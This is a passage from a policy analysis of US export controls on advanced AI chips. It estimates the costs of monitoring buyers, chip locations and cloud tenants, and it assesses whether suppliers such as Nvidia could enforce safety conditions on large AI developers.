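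In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy for some chips bound for China, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to PRIA's web summary of the rule, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork. The two estimates do not match well, since 100 applications at 29.7 minutes each would take almost 50 hours. Even 50 hours would cost only about $7,400. But every H200 that goes to China under a licence must first pass an inspection in the United States, and those inspections must cost far more than the paperwork.

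A second BIS estimate has the same gap. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended, would extend its restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of. BIS estimated that a one-year suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications, according to PRIA's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*. At 29.7 minutes each, that saves about 121 hours across all American exporters. But exporters have to research who owns each of their customers to find out which ones the rule covers. The estimate leaves out this research because an exporter that finds no covered customers files no application. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and exporters still don't know whether they will need systems to do the research.

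The November 2026 rule on remote access will also create a lot of work besides applications. It runs to 132 pages, according to National Law Review. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to measure the computing power they provide across their entire customer base, and may have to renegotiate contracts with customers, who may then have to change contracts with their own customers. Assuming an operator has 50 customer contracts and a lawyer spends ten hours amending each at $800 an hour, the amendments alone would cost $400,000.

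### An estimate for 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud operator in Malaysia has 10,000 GB300 chips, worth about $450 million, and rents them to 50 tenants. The table shows the estimated yearly cost of checking the buyer, the chips' location and the tenants. Published figures come from a source, derived figures are calculated from published ones, and assumed figures are guesses that readers can replace with their own.

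| Part | Inputs | Cost per chip per year | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's compliance team | About 36 staff (published), expanded tenfold at $300,000 each (assumed), spread over about seven million chips (derived) | $15 | Nvidia |
| Checks on resellers | Two checks of 40 hours at $150 an hour (assumed) | $1 | Nvidia or the server maker |
| Location software | $10 per chip (assumed) | $10 | Nvidia |
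| Site inspections | Two visits at $20,000 each (assumed) | $4 | Nvidia |
| Customer checks by the operator | 20 hours for each of 50 customers at $150 an hour, plus two full-time staff (assumed) | $75 | The operator |
| Total | Sum of the rows above | $105 | |
| Delay, per day | 10% yearly financing cost and a five-year life (assumed) | $37 for each day | Whoever owns the chips |

Monitoring the cluster would cost about $1.05 million a year in total, or 0.23% of what the chips cost. Over five years, that adds up to about 1.2%.

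The count of seven million chips is based on Huang's figures from October 2025. Nvidia has shipped many more since, so its compliance team would cost less per chip than the table shows.

The software figure covers running the service and following up on chips that stop reporting. At $10 a year, it is about 0.02% of the price of a GB300. Nvidia has already written the software, largely for maintenance, so the extra cost of using it to verify location could be lower. The cost would be higher if Nvidia had to build a system that could resist a skilled attacker.

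The $20,000 assumed for each inspection would pay two people for a week, plus travel, to check a random sample of machines. Big sites need samples hardly larger than small ones do, so inspecting them costs little per chip. Even if a supplier wanted to detect when 1% of machines were missing, rather than 5%, and this raised the cost of each visit to $100,000, inspections would come to only $20 per chip.

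The operator's two extra staff are a compliance officer and an engineer who measures how much computing power each customer uses. They account for $60 of the $105. An operator that already employs such people would spend less.

The cost of delay has two parts. An owner that has borrowed the price of a chip pays interest on it, and the chip loses value while it waits in a warehouse because newer models keep arriving. With the table's assumptions, the daily cost is

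($45,000 × 0.10 + $45,000 ÷ 5) ÷ 365 ≈ $37.

For 10,000 chips, that is $370,000 a day, so three idle days cost slightly more than a year of monitoring. Even if actual monitoring costs were five times those in the table, a year of monitoring would cost only as much as two weeks of delay. The delay figure excludes rent on an empty building and any penalties for serving customers late.

Monitoring costs more per chip for small buyers, because many of these costs do not shrink with the order. The same two reseller checks would add $167 per chip for a rack of 72 and $1,500 per chip for a single server with eight. A supplier will be tempted to skip the checks on small orders, which gives a smuggler a reason to place many small orders.

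### How the cost rises with what the supplier wants to know

Identifying the buyer costs about $16 per chip a year in this estimate. Checking the chip's location as well brings the total to $30, and adding the tenant brings it to $105. Checking location is cheap because software does most of it. Checking tenants costs more because people have to read ownership records and follow up on questions, and because a chip can have several tenants in a year but may only ever have one owner.

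The $30 version would be enough for smuggling, which is mainly a question of who buys the chip and where it goes. Monitoring seven million chips this way would cost $210 million a year. The estimate Tavenner cites works out to about 225,000 smuggled chips a year. If monitoring stopped half of them, it would cost roughly $1,900 per chip stopped, about 4% of the price of a GB300. Half is a guess, and if monitoring stopped only a tenth, the cost would be about $9,300 per chip. The smuggling estimate is also very uncertain.

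Checking the workload need not cost much money either. Suppose a verifier confirms a developer's training record by repeating 1% of the training on similar chips. A $45,000 chip with a five-year life loses $9,000 of value a year, so repeating 1% of its work would cost about $90 in chip time, plus electricity and staff. Repeating 5% would cost $450 in chip time. With the other checks, the total would be about $555 per chip a year, or 1.2% of the price. This estimate may be too low because the method is unproven on today's largest models.

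A developer would object mainly to handing over saved copies of its model and some of its data. If a training run cost $100 million, checking 1% of it would cost about $1 million, but a leaked copy of the final model would give a competitor the result of the whole run. The developer would have to be extremely confident in the verifier's security to accept that risk.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer pass a check without exposing its model, but they are still far too slow and expensive for large models. The fairly cheap checks available now expose the model.

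Confidentiality is already a problem at the tenant level. A competitor could use a neocloud's customer list to decide whom to approach, and Nvidia is partly a competitor, since it rents computing power back from companies that buy its chips and can let others use it. An operator may therefore refuse to give Nvidia names even when collecting them costs almost nothing. Such refusals also prevent the most useful check on a company that splits its rentals among ten operators, which is to combine their customer lists.

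An independent auditor could total each tenant's rentals across operators without showing the tenant lists to Nvidia. Each operator would tell the auditor who its tenants were and how much they rented, and the auditor would report only the tenants whose total exceeded the limit. Assuming the auditor charged each operator $200,000 a year, an operator with 10,000 chips would pay $20 per chip a year. Operators would have to trust the auditor, and tenants could still avoid being reported by splitting their rentals among names that nobody had linked.

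### What the November halt cost

The halt on server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia shows the financial harm that can follow when a supplier cannot tell acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones quickly enough. CNA reports that billions of dollars had gone into AI infrastructure in the region, much of it because of Chinese demand, and that the new restrictions have put much of that investment at risk. Aolani lost access to about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop its deal with the company.

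The bankers did not lend the $500 million and can lend it to somebody else, so it is not a $500 million loss. The money would have bought about 11,000 GB300s at the price in Megaspeed's records. Aolani loses whatever it would have earned from those chips, plus anything it has already spent on the project.

The rule was meant to cause some of these losses. BIS wanted to stop large rentals to Chinese companies, and Aolani's project depended on one. The losses of buyers with no Chinese tenants are harder to justify. If such a buyer had 10,000 chips held up for 30 days, the delay would cost about $11 million by the estimate above, which is more than the cost of ten years of monitoring. A supplier with reliable records of its customers' tenants could have let that order through.

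Unclear instructions made things worse. A cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the licence, although the 90 days had already begun. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), provides for case-by-case review of applications, so a banker cannot tell in advance whether a project will get its licence. Servers already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, as WilmerHale notes, but orders still in the factory did not.

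Publishing a worked example of an acceptable application on the same day as the rule would have cost BIS very little and might have saved some operators several weeks. BIS has to process the licences but did not direct the drafting of the rule, so it may not have decided by then what it would accept.

Nvidia's own losses are hard to estimate. It booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary, but most of those goods never went to Singapore, so that figure doesn't measure the amount at risk. If buyers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them the ones it held back, while a Malaysian landlord with a finished building and no servers has no similar way to limit its losses.

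### Who pays and who gains

In the estimate, the cloud operator pays $75 of the $105 annual cost per chip, although Nvidia earns far more from selling each chip than the operator spends on checks. The operator may be able to pass the cost on to renters. The full $105 is 1.2 cents an hour over the 8,760 hours in a year, which renters would hardly notice on a chip that costs them several dollars an hour. Nvidia could also bear the whole cost by cutting its price by 1.2%, which would cover five years of monitoring.

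Small operators have more reason to worry about the cost. A neocloud with 500 chips that hires one compliance officer for $300,000 a year spends $600 per chip, eight times what the larger operator spends per chip on all its customer checks. It could instead hire a specialist firm or rent out its chips through a bigger company that already does the checks, but monitoring would still favour large operators.

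The November rule also favours American cloud companies, because in Malaysia and the other four listed countries their suppliers can file a monthly report instead of getting a licence. If each report takes one person a full day at $150 an hour, reporting costs about $14,000 a year. A Malaysian competitor with the same chips and tenants has to wait for a licence, and each day of waiting costs it $37 per chip. Amazon or Microsoft could gain customers as a result.

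Landlords and host governments pay too. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, and the landlord must now find another or go without the rent. Malaysia has to pay officials to inspect data centres and check customs declarations. If it does too little, it could lose shipments and also face import restrictions or other penalties, which the Commerce Department has said it will consider against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule.

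The United States gets most of the security benefit but has spent little on enforcement abroad. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024, for everything from AI chips to aircraft parts. Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 were worth four times that annual budget. Grunewald and Fist pointed out in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Assuming each officer costs $500,000 a year, ten more would cost $5 million a year, about the price of 111 GB300s.

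Some companies profit directly from monitoring. Law firms sell advice on the new rule, and developers of location technology have lobbied for a law that would require such technology. Nvidia has a reason to pay for monitoring too, because knowing who rents its chips and how heavily they use them would help it forecast demand. Its customers have another reason to distrust it as a result.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

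Chipmakers argue that these burdens could do lasting damage. Commenting on BIS's October 2022 chip rules, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) asked the agency to consider the "unnecessarily harmful impacts of regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden" when it writes rules. In 2025, opponents of the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, similarly argued that overzealous export controls could alienate America's partners and drive them to rivals, including Chinese suppliers, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*.

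If Nvidia alone demanded tenants' names, a buyer could turn to AMD, and Nvidia would lose a sale without making anyone easier to monitor. A government rule prevents this because BIS's chip controls also apply to AMD's accelerators. A buyer also cannot avoid the new data-centre controls by choosing a server made abroad with mostly non-American parts. US export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that companies cannot use that exemption when they know the server will be put to a restricted use.

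That leaves Chinese suppliers, and the evidence that they could take many of these sales is weak so far. CNA reports that China's leading AI developers still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors, particularly for the early stages of training, despite the government's push for domestic alternatives. They would presumably use more Chinese chips if those chips were good enough and available. TechInsights also found parts made by TSMC in Huawei's newer processors in 2025, which suggests that Huawei had trouble making enough of its own. A Malaysian neocloud that wanted 10,000 Chinese accelerators would have to compete with those developers to buy them.

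Nvidia can point to China. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the market for AI accelerators there had fallen from 95% to zero. That is strong evidence that buyers find other suppliers when they cannot buy Nvidia's chips at all, but it is of little use for predicting how they would react to a cost of 0.23% a year. Leaving Nvidia would also require a buyer to rewrite software and retrain engineers, and few would do that to save $105 per chip.

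Shortages further weaken the industry's warning that monitoring will drive buyers away. Demand for advanced chips still exceeded supply in late 2025, according to Mondaq, and Nvidia's revenue has grown quickly since. While buyers are waiting for chips, a supplier can replace any who leave. If supply catches up with demand, or Huawei can make many more chips, buyers will have more choice and the warning will deserve more weight. Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds run its location software dates only from 30 November 2026, so it is too early to see whether any will leave because of it.

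The industry has a stronger case when it complains about uncertainty. Aolani's bankers stopped lending after a rule change, and a location check at $10 per chip would not have made them stop. Distrust could also reduce sales, since a foreign bank or ministry might accept the price of monitoring but refuse to share the data.

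## Which safety conditions could a supplier enforce?

A sceptic could make a short case against private safety conditions:

1. A condition changes a buyer's behaviour only if the supplier can detect a breach and punish it.
2. Chip suppliers cannot see what people do with their chips.
3. A supplier therefore loses little by announcing a condition, and the announcement changes little.

More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary after Nvidia blocked the company, which fits this argument well. But the argument doesn't account for conditions that require much less observation than others, or for buyers that have far more to lose.

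The first premise is mostly right. Some companies will keep a promise that nobody checks, because their lawyers read contracts and their employees may talk. A written condition also gives journalists and whistleblowers something to compare the facts with, as Microsoft's terms of service did in the Israeli case. None of this will stop a buyer that intends to cheat. The premise also omits that the supplier must want to look for violations and must act on what it finds. Nvidia did both at least once, to enforce a restriction that protected its own sales.

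### The ban on GeForce cards in data centres

Nvidia's GeForce graphics cards are made for gamers, but they can also train AI models and cost much less than the accelerators Nvidia sells to data centres. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for the GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to use the card. The Register (2018) reported that the new terms ruled out "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing.

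Nvidia put its ban on using GeForce cards in data centers in the driver's license agreement, so it applied to whoever installed the software, however many times the card had changed hands. Nvidia justified the ban by saying that the cards were never designed to run around the clock in crowded racks. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* notes that many people saw the change as a way to make customers buy the more expensive Tesla chips.

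Nvidia began to enforce the ban within weeks. TechPowerUp reproduced a machine-translated notice, dated 21 December 2017, from Sakura Internet, a large Japanese data-centre company that rented out servers with Nvidia's Titan X cards. The notice said Nvidia had written to Sakura that downloading the GeForce driver onto those servers infringed Nvidia's copyright, and had urged Sakura to stop offering them. It also said Sakura was suspending new orders for the Titan X servers while it consulted experts, but would continue to offer servers with Tesla chips.

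Nvidia could detect this use without an inspector because Sakura advertised the servers. It also had leverage over Sakura, which relied on Nvidia for its other GPU servers. Nvidia stood to earn more from every customer who switched to Tesla GPUs, whereas a safety condition offers no such gain and may lose the supplier a sale.

The Sakura case is the only well-documented enforcement of the ban. Nvidia does not appear to have taken anyone to court over it, and rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai have openly listed GeForce cards for years. According to DatacenterDynamics, Nvidia said at the time that it did not intend to stop researchers who used the cards below data-centre scale. But *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the cloud company Lambda, pointed out that Nvidia had not defined a data centre. A vague restriction lets the supplier choose whom to pursue, but honest buyers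 cannot tell whether they are complying. A safety condition would need clear definitions of a training run, a safety test and an incident.

The ban is still in force, and Nvidia dropped the blockchain exception in the February 2025 version of its driver licence. The licence ends automatically if the user breaks any of its terms. Users must supply "reasonably requested information" so that Nvidia can verify their compliance, and they promise to obey US export law, including its limits on end users and end use.

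The licence seems to cover drivers for data-centre chips too, although large customers may have separate agreements. If it does, Nvidia already has a contract with any tenant who installs the driver on a rented bare-metal server. Nvidia could ask that tenant about compliance directly, without going through the server maker, distributor and cloud company, but it would first have to find out who the tenant was. It could also add a safety condition to future versions of the licence without renegotiating any server sales.

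### Five conditions, graded by what someone must observe

The sceptic's second premise is true of some conditions and largely irrelevant to others. The table lists five conditions that a supplier might set.

| Condition | What someone must observe | Best source of evidence | How well a supplier could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale to a named firm | The buyer and its affiliates | Order books of server makers and distributors | Well for the named firm, badly for a new company run by the same people |
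| No move to another country | The location of each chip | Location software and inspections | Fairly well for newer chips, if the operator cooperates |
| No rental to certain tenants | Who rents the chips and who owns the renter | The operator's customer records | No better than the operator does |
| No training run above a set size without a published safety framework | The size of the run, and whether the framework exists | The developer for the size, its website for the framework | Badly for the size, easily for the framework |
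| Safety testing or incident reporting by the developer | Whether the tests took place and whether the reports are complete | Public documents, outside auditors and employees | Easily for what the developer publishes, partly for what it leaves out |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check whether a developer has published one. The difficulty with the fourth condition is knowing when it applies. Suppose it applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time). An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run would take

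10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 H100s.

Nvidia could not reliably tell whether an operator was using its chips for one run of that size or several smaller ones. But it could apply the condition to developers instead of runs, by requiring a framework from any developer with access to more than 32,000 H100s. This rule would include some companies that never train a large model, though publishing a framework would be a small burden for them. It would miss a developer that hid part of its capacity or trained for much longer than 90 days.

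The supplier does not have to observe the chips to check the fifth condition. A developer can publish a model's safety test results, and the supplier can check that they came out before the model did. An outside auditor could then examine the test records and interview the people who ran the tests. The auditor would tell the supplier only whether the developer had done what it promised, so the supplier would never handle the model or the developer's data.

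An auditor can still miss a lot. A developer might run weak tests or leave an incident out of the records it shows. It might also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a condition tied to release would not cover that period. Employees are the most likely source of evidence about a hidden incident, so a supplier would benefit from giving them a way to report one. Checking documents can verify that a developer followed a procedure, but not that its model is safe. A supplier could still learn more from those documents than from a GPU's electricity use.

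### What could a supplier withhold?

A supplier's most powerful penalty is to refuse future orders. A milder version is to move a customer down the queue. At the $37 per chip per day estimated earlier, delaying 100,000 GB300s by 30 days would cost their buyer about $111 million. While chips are scarce, the supplier would lose very little, because it could sell the delayed chips to another customer.

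Withholding software gives a supplier only limited power to enforce safety conditions. When a user breaks the driver licence, NVIDIA can demand that the user stop using the driver and destroy every copy, and it can ask a court for an order to protect its copyright. But the installed driver would keep working, and a court order would be of little use against a smuggler in Shanghai. Refusing updates would hurt the user more over time, because new models often need new software. It would also leave security flaws open on servers used by innocent tenants, so a responsible supplier would hesitate to do it.

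Nvidia could stop its engineers from helping the customer. Its driver licence does not oblige it to provide support without a separate agreement, so it could immediately stop helping a customer with no support contract, but such a customer probably relies very little on Nvidia's engineers. A developer with a support contract and a stalled training run would be affected far more.

A supplier could also make the hardware warranty depend on compliance. If 5% of the chips in a 10,000-chip cluster failed each year, replacing them at $45,000 each would cost $22.5 million a year. Losing the warranty would therefore be a substantial penalty for an honest but careless operator. But many buyers get their warranty from the server maker, which would have to agree to refuse the claim. The penalty would also deter smugglers less, because they rarely send broken boards back to the manufacturer.

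### When would the threat deter a buyer?

A buyer that cares only about money will comply if its expected loss from cheating exceeds its gain. If *p* is the chance of discovery, *L* the loss on discovery and *G* the gain, the condition deters when

*p* × *L* > *G*, or *p* > *G* ÷ *L*.

Suppose a cloud operator could gain $3.8 million by reselling some servers, but would lose $20 million if the supplier found out and cut it off. To deter the resale, the chance of discovery must exceed 3.8 ÷ 20, or 19%. The $20 million is the profit the operator would have made from chips it could no longer buy, which is much less than their price. If it earned 10% on what it spent, it would lose that much only if it had planned to buy $200 million of chips.

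The calculation assumes that the supplier always punishes a breach it discovers. If the operator thinks there is only a 50% chance of punishment, the chance of discovery must exceed 38% to deter a breach. If it thinks the chance of punishment is below 19%, even certain discovery will not deter it. Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed may have weakened its later threats, because other buyers can see that hardware kept arriving after the block.

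A shell company set up for one purchase has no future orders to lose, so *L* is close to zero and even certain discovery would not deter it. A supplier could ask for a refundable deposit, but it would have to exceed $3.8 million if discovery were certain and $20 million if the chance of discovery were 19%. Few honest start-ups could afford to tie up that much money. The supplier could also deliver the order in instalments and check that each batch was running before sending the next. The shell company could still ship everything away after the last delivery, but it would first have to pay for a real data centre.

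A supplier can't threaten the people behind a shell company with prison, as prosecutors can. If it suspects that a buyer is a shell company, its most useful response is therefore to refuse the first order or give its evidence to the authorities.

A large AI developer, by contrast, might be deterred by even a small chance of losing Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If losing Nvidia's chips raised that bill by a tenth, it would cost OpenAI $5 billion. If OpenAI could gain $300 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model early, a chance of discovery above 6% would be enough to deter it. The $300 million is an assumption, and a developer in a close race might put a much higher value on being first.

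### The largest developers are easy to find

The best argument that suppliers could enforce safety conditions is that the developers of the most capable models are few, rich and hard to hide. They need more chips every year and use them in enormous buildings whose locations are public. Safety conditions may matter most for these companies, whose chip use is also the easiest for suppliers to see.

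Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. The table combines those estimates with ownership and hardware details from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and related Epoch research. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

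| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Who owns most of the chips | Main types of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google | Google TPU |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta | Nvidia |
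| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceXAI | Nvidia |

These are medians, and some are very uncertain. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million. But even the smallest of the five had about 19 times the 32,000 H100s needed for a 10²⁶-operation run in 90 days. A supplier could therefore know, without measuring their training runs, that all five could exceed the threshold.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A supplier could therefore reach most of the leading developers through perhaps ten contracts, without passing a flow-down clause along a chain of distributors.

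Outsiders can already identify many of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic uses them. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at 946 megawatts. A site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, is third at 824 megawatts. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, almost a third more, which would make it the largest, but there is no disagreement about who owns the site.

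Epoch worked this out from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, without access to Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia has those records, so it can't plausibly claim to know less than Epoch about the same buildings.

### Where the reply is weaker

Epoch AI's data have some large gaps, and one of the biggest is in Malaysia. Epoch estimates that DayOne Nusajaya, a data centre in Johor, held about 280,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, but it lists neither an owner nor a user for the chips. A Chinese tenant at the limit in the new US rule would use less than 0.3% of that capacity. Epoch names Oracle as the owner of a smaller site in Batam, Indonesia, but lists no user. Nvidia may know who uses both sites, but public information is poorest in the region where most of the alleged diversion took place.

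Epoch's list also has gaps outside Southeast Asia. It gives no user for CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, and it concentrates on sites that will eventually need about 100 megawatts or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A cluster big enough for a 10²⁶-operation run could be missing from the list, because it needs only about 41 megawatts at the power rating of Nvidia's H100 servers.

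The user of a known cluster can also change quickly. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic the entire site, which has around 300,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That deal became public because both companies are famous, but a similar deal between obscure companies might not become public.

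The five developers also use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Their total in the table is about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were operating at the end of 2025. That leaves about 10 million for everyone else, including smaller model developers and companies that run recommender systems. A GPT-4-scale training run would take about 7,000 H100s for 90 days, which is less than 0.1% of that remainder.

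If the danger comes mainly from the newest and largest models, a supplier can find nearly everyone who could build one. But if a dangerous model needs only as much computing power as GPT-4 did, a supplier that watches five famous companies will miss most of the developers who could build it. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the number who could build a dangerous model may grow each year.

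The customers a supplier knows most about are also the hardest to punish. Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 14% of its revenue in the October 2026 quarter, or about $16 billion. Cutting off a customer that large would give it a strong reason to design its own chips, so a short delay is a more believable threat than a ban.

### Developers that rent from several clouds

Each cloud company sees only its own share of the computing an AI developer rents. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has also signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, and it added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI in 2026.

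Nvidia could roughly estimate the total computing power OpenAI uses, because OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia chips, but only if the cloud companies told Nvidia how much they rented to OpenAI. It could not do the same for Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's chips in late 2025, measured by power use. Anthropic could carry out a large training run entirely on Amazon's chips, and Nvidia would have no record of it.

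A supplier's penalty is also weaker against a developer that can use other companies' chips. If Nvidia refused to supply cloud companies with chips for Anthropic's use, Anthropic could try to rent more Trainium chips and TPUs. Google would be even harder to punish, because it holds around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which depend mainly on Nvidia, had a little over half of the five developers' combined computing power.

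Renting from several clouds matters much less for a condition about the developer's own conduct. OpenAI can publish one safety framework and one set of test results that apply wherever it trains the model. Microsoft, Oracle or Nvidia could each check those documents without help from the others.

Each cloud provider might prefer that somebody else impose the penalty. If Microsoft alone cut off a developer for skipping safety tests, Oracle could take the business. The companies could all refuse to serve the developer, but competitors that agree on whom not to serve risk breaking competition law. They could more safely adopt the same published standard and each decide separately how to respond to a breach. A law that applied to all of them would remove the problem.

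### Why a supplier may prefer not to know

A supplier with good access to information can still choose not to use it. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, a $100 million order earns the supplier about $75 million before research, salaries and other overheads. If the supplier investigates and finds that the buyer is breaking a condition, it has to give up that money or ignore its own rule, a choice it can avoid by not investigating.

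A supplier is less tempted to waive its safety conditions during a shortage, when another customer will take the chips. The temptation will grow if supply catches up with demand, because refusing a customer will then mean losing the sale. A supplier that enforces its conditions in 2026 may therefore stop doing so in a slower year.

Knowledge can also create legal liability. A supplier that learns of a planned diversion and ships anyway may commit an export offence. Breaking a private safety condition is not in itself illegal, so a supplier that learned of a skipped safety test would not face the same legal risk. But if it kept supplying the developer and the model later caused serious harm, victims could argue in court that the supplier had known of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the supplier not to collect test results.

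That advice would be risky because export law counts wilful avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge. But an investigator has to show that the company avoided the facts on purpose, and a busy company can have innocent reasons for not asking. Huang's testimony shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. Gioino reports that, according to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped. A chief executive may honestly not know such details, but knowing so little also helped Huang because his defence rested on what he and Nvidia had believed.

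The government can alert a supplier to a particular customer by sending an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells the company that it needs a licence to supply that customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. In his written testimony, Huang said Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the government and that its board had set up a committee to oversee export controls. If that committee asks managers for awkward findings, they could find it harder to withhold them.

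The November 2026 rule treats a data centre's refusal to explain who its customers are as a red flag, so a supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking. National Law Review also advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would catch a change in use after delivery. The duty to ask covers who the customers are, but no one has to ask how they test their models.

A supplier could create a similar duty by contract. For example, Nvidia's agreements with the largest cloud companies could require an auditor's certificate each year for every tenant with access to more than 32,000 H100 equivalents. The certificate would confirm that the tenant had published a safety framework, run the tests it promised and reported its incidents. If a certificate did not arrive, Nvidia would automatically pause deliveries of chips meant for that tenant, without having to discover a breach or decide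 to investigate one.

The arrangement would suit large developers that expect to order again, but it would do nothing about shell companies. Nvidia could also waive the pause for a customer it did not want to offend. Publishing the certificates would show outsiders when one was missing, but they would still need the delivery records to know whether Nvidia had stopped shipping.
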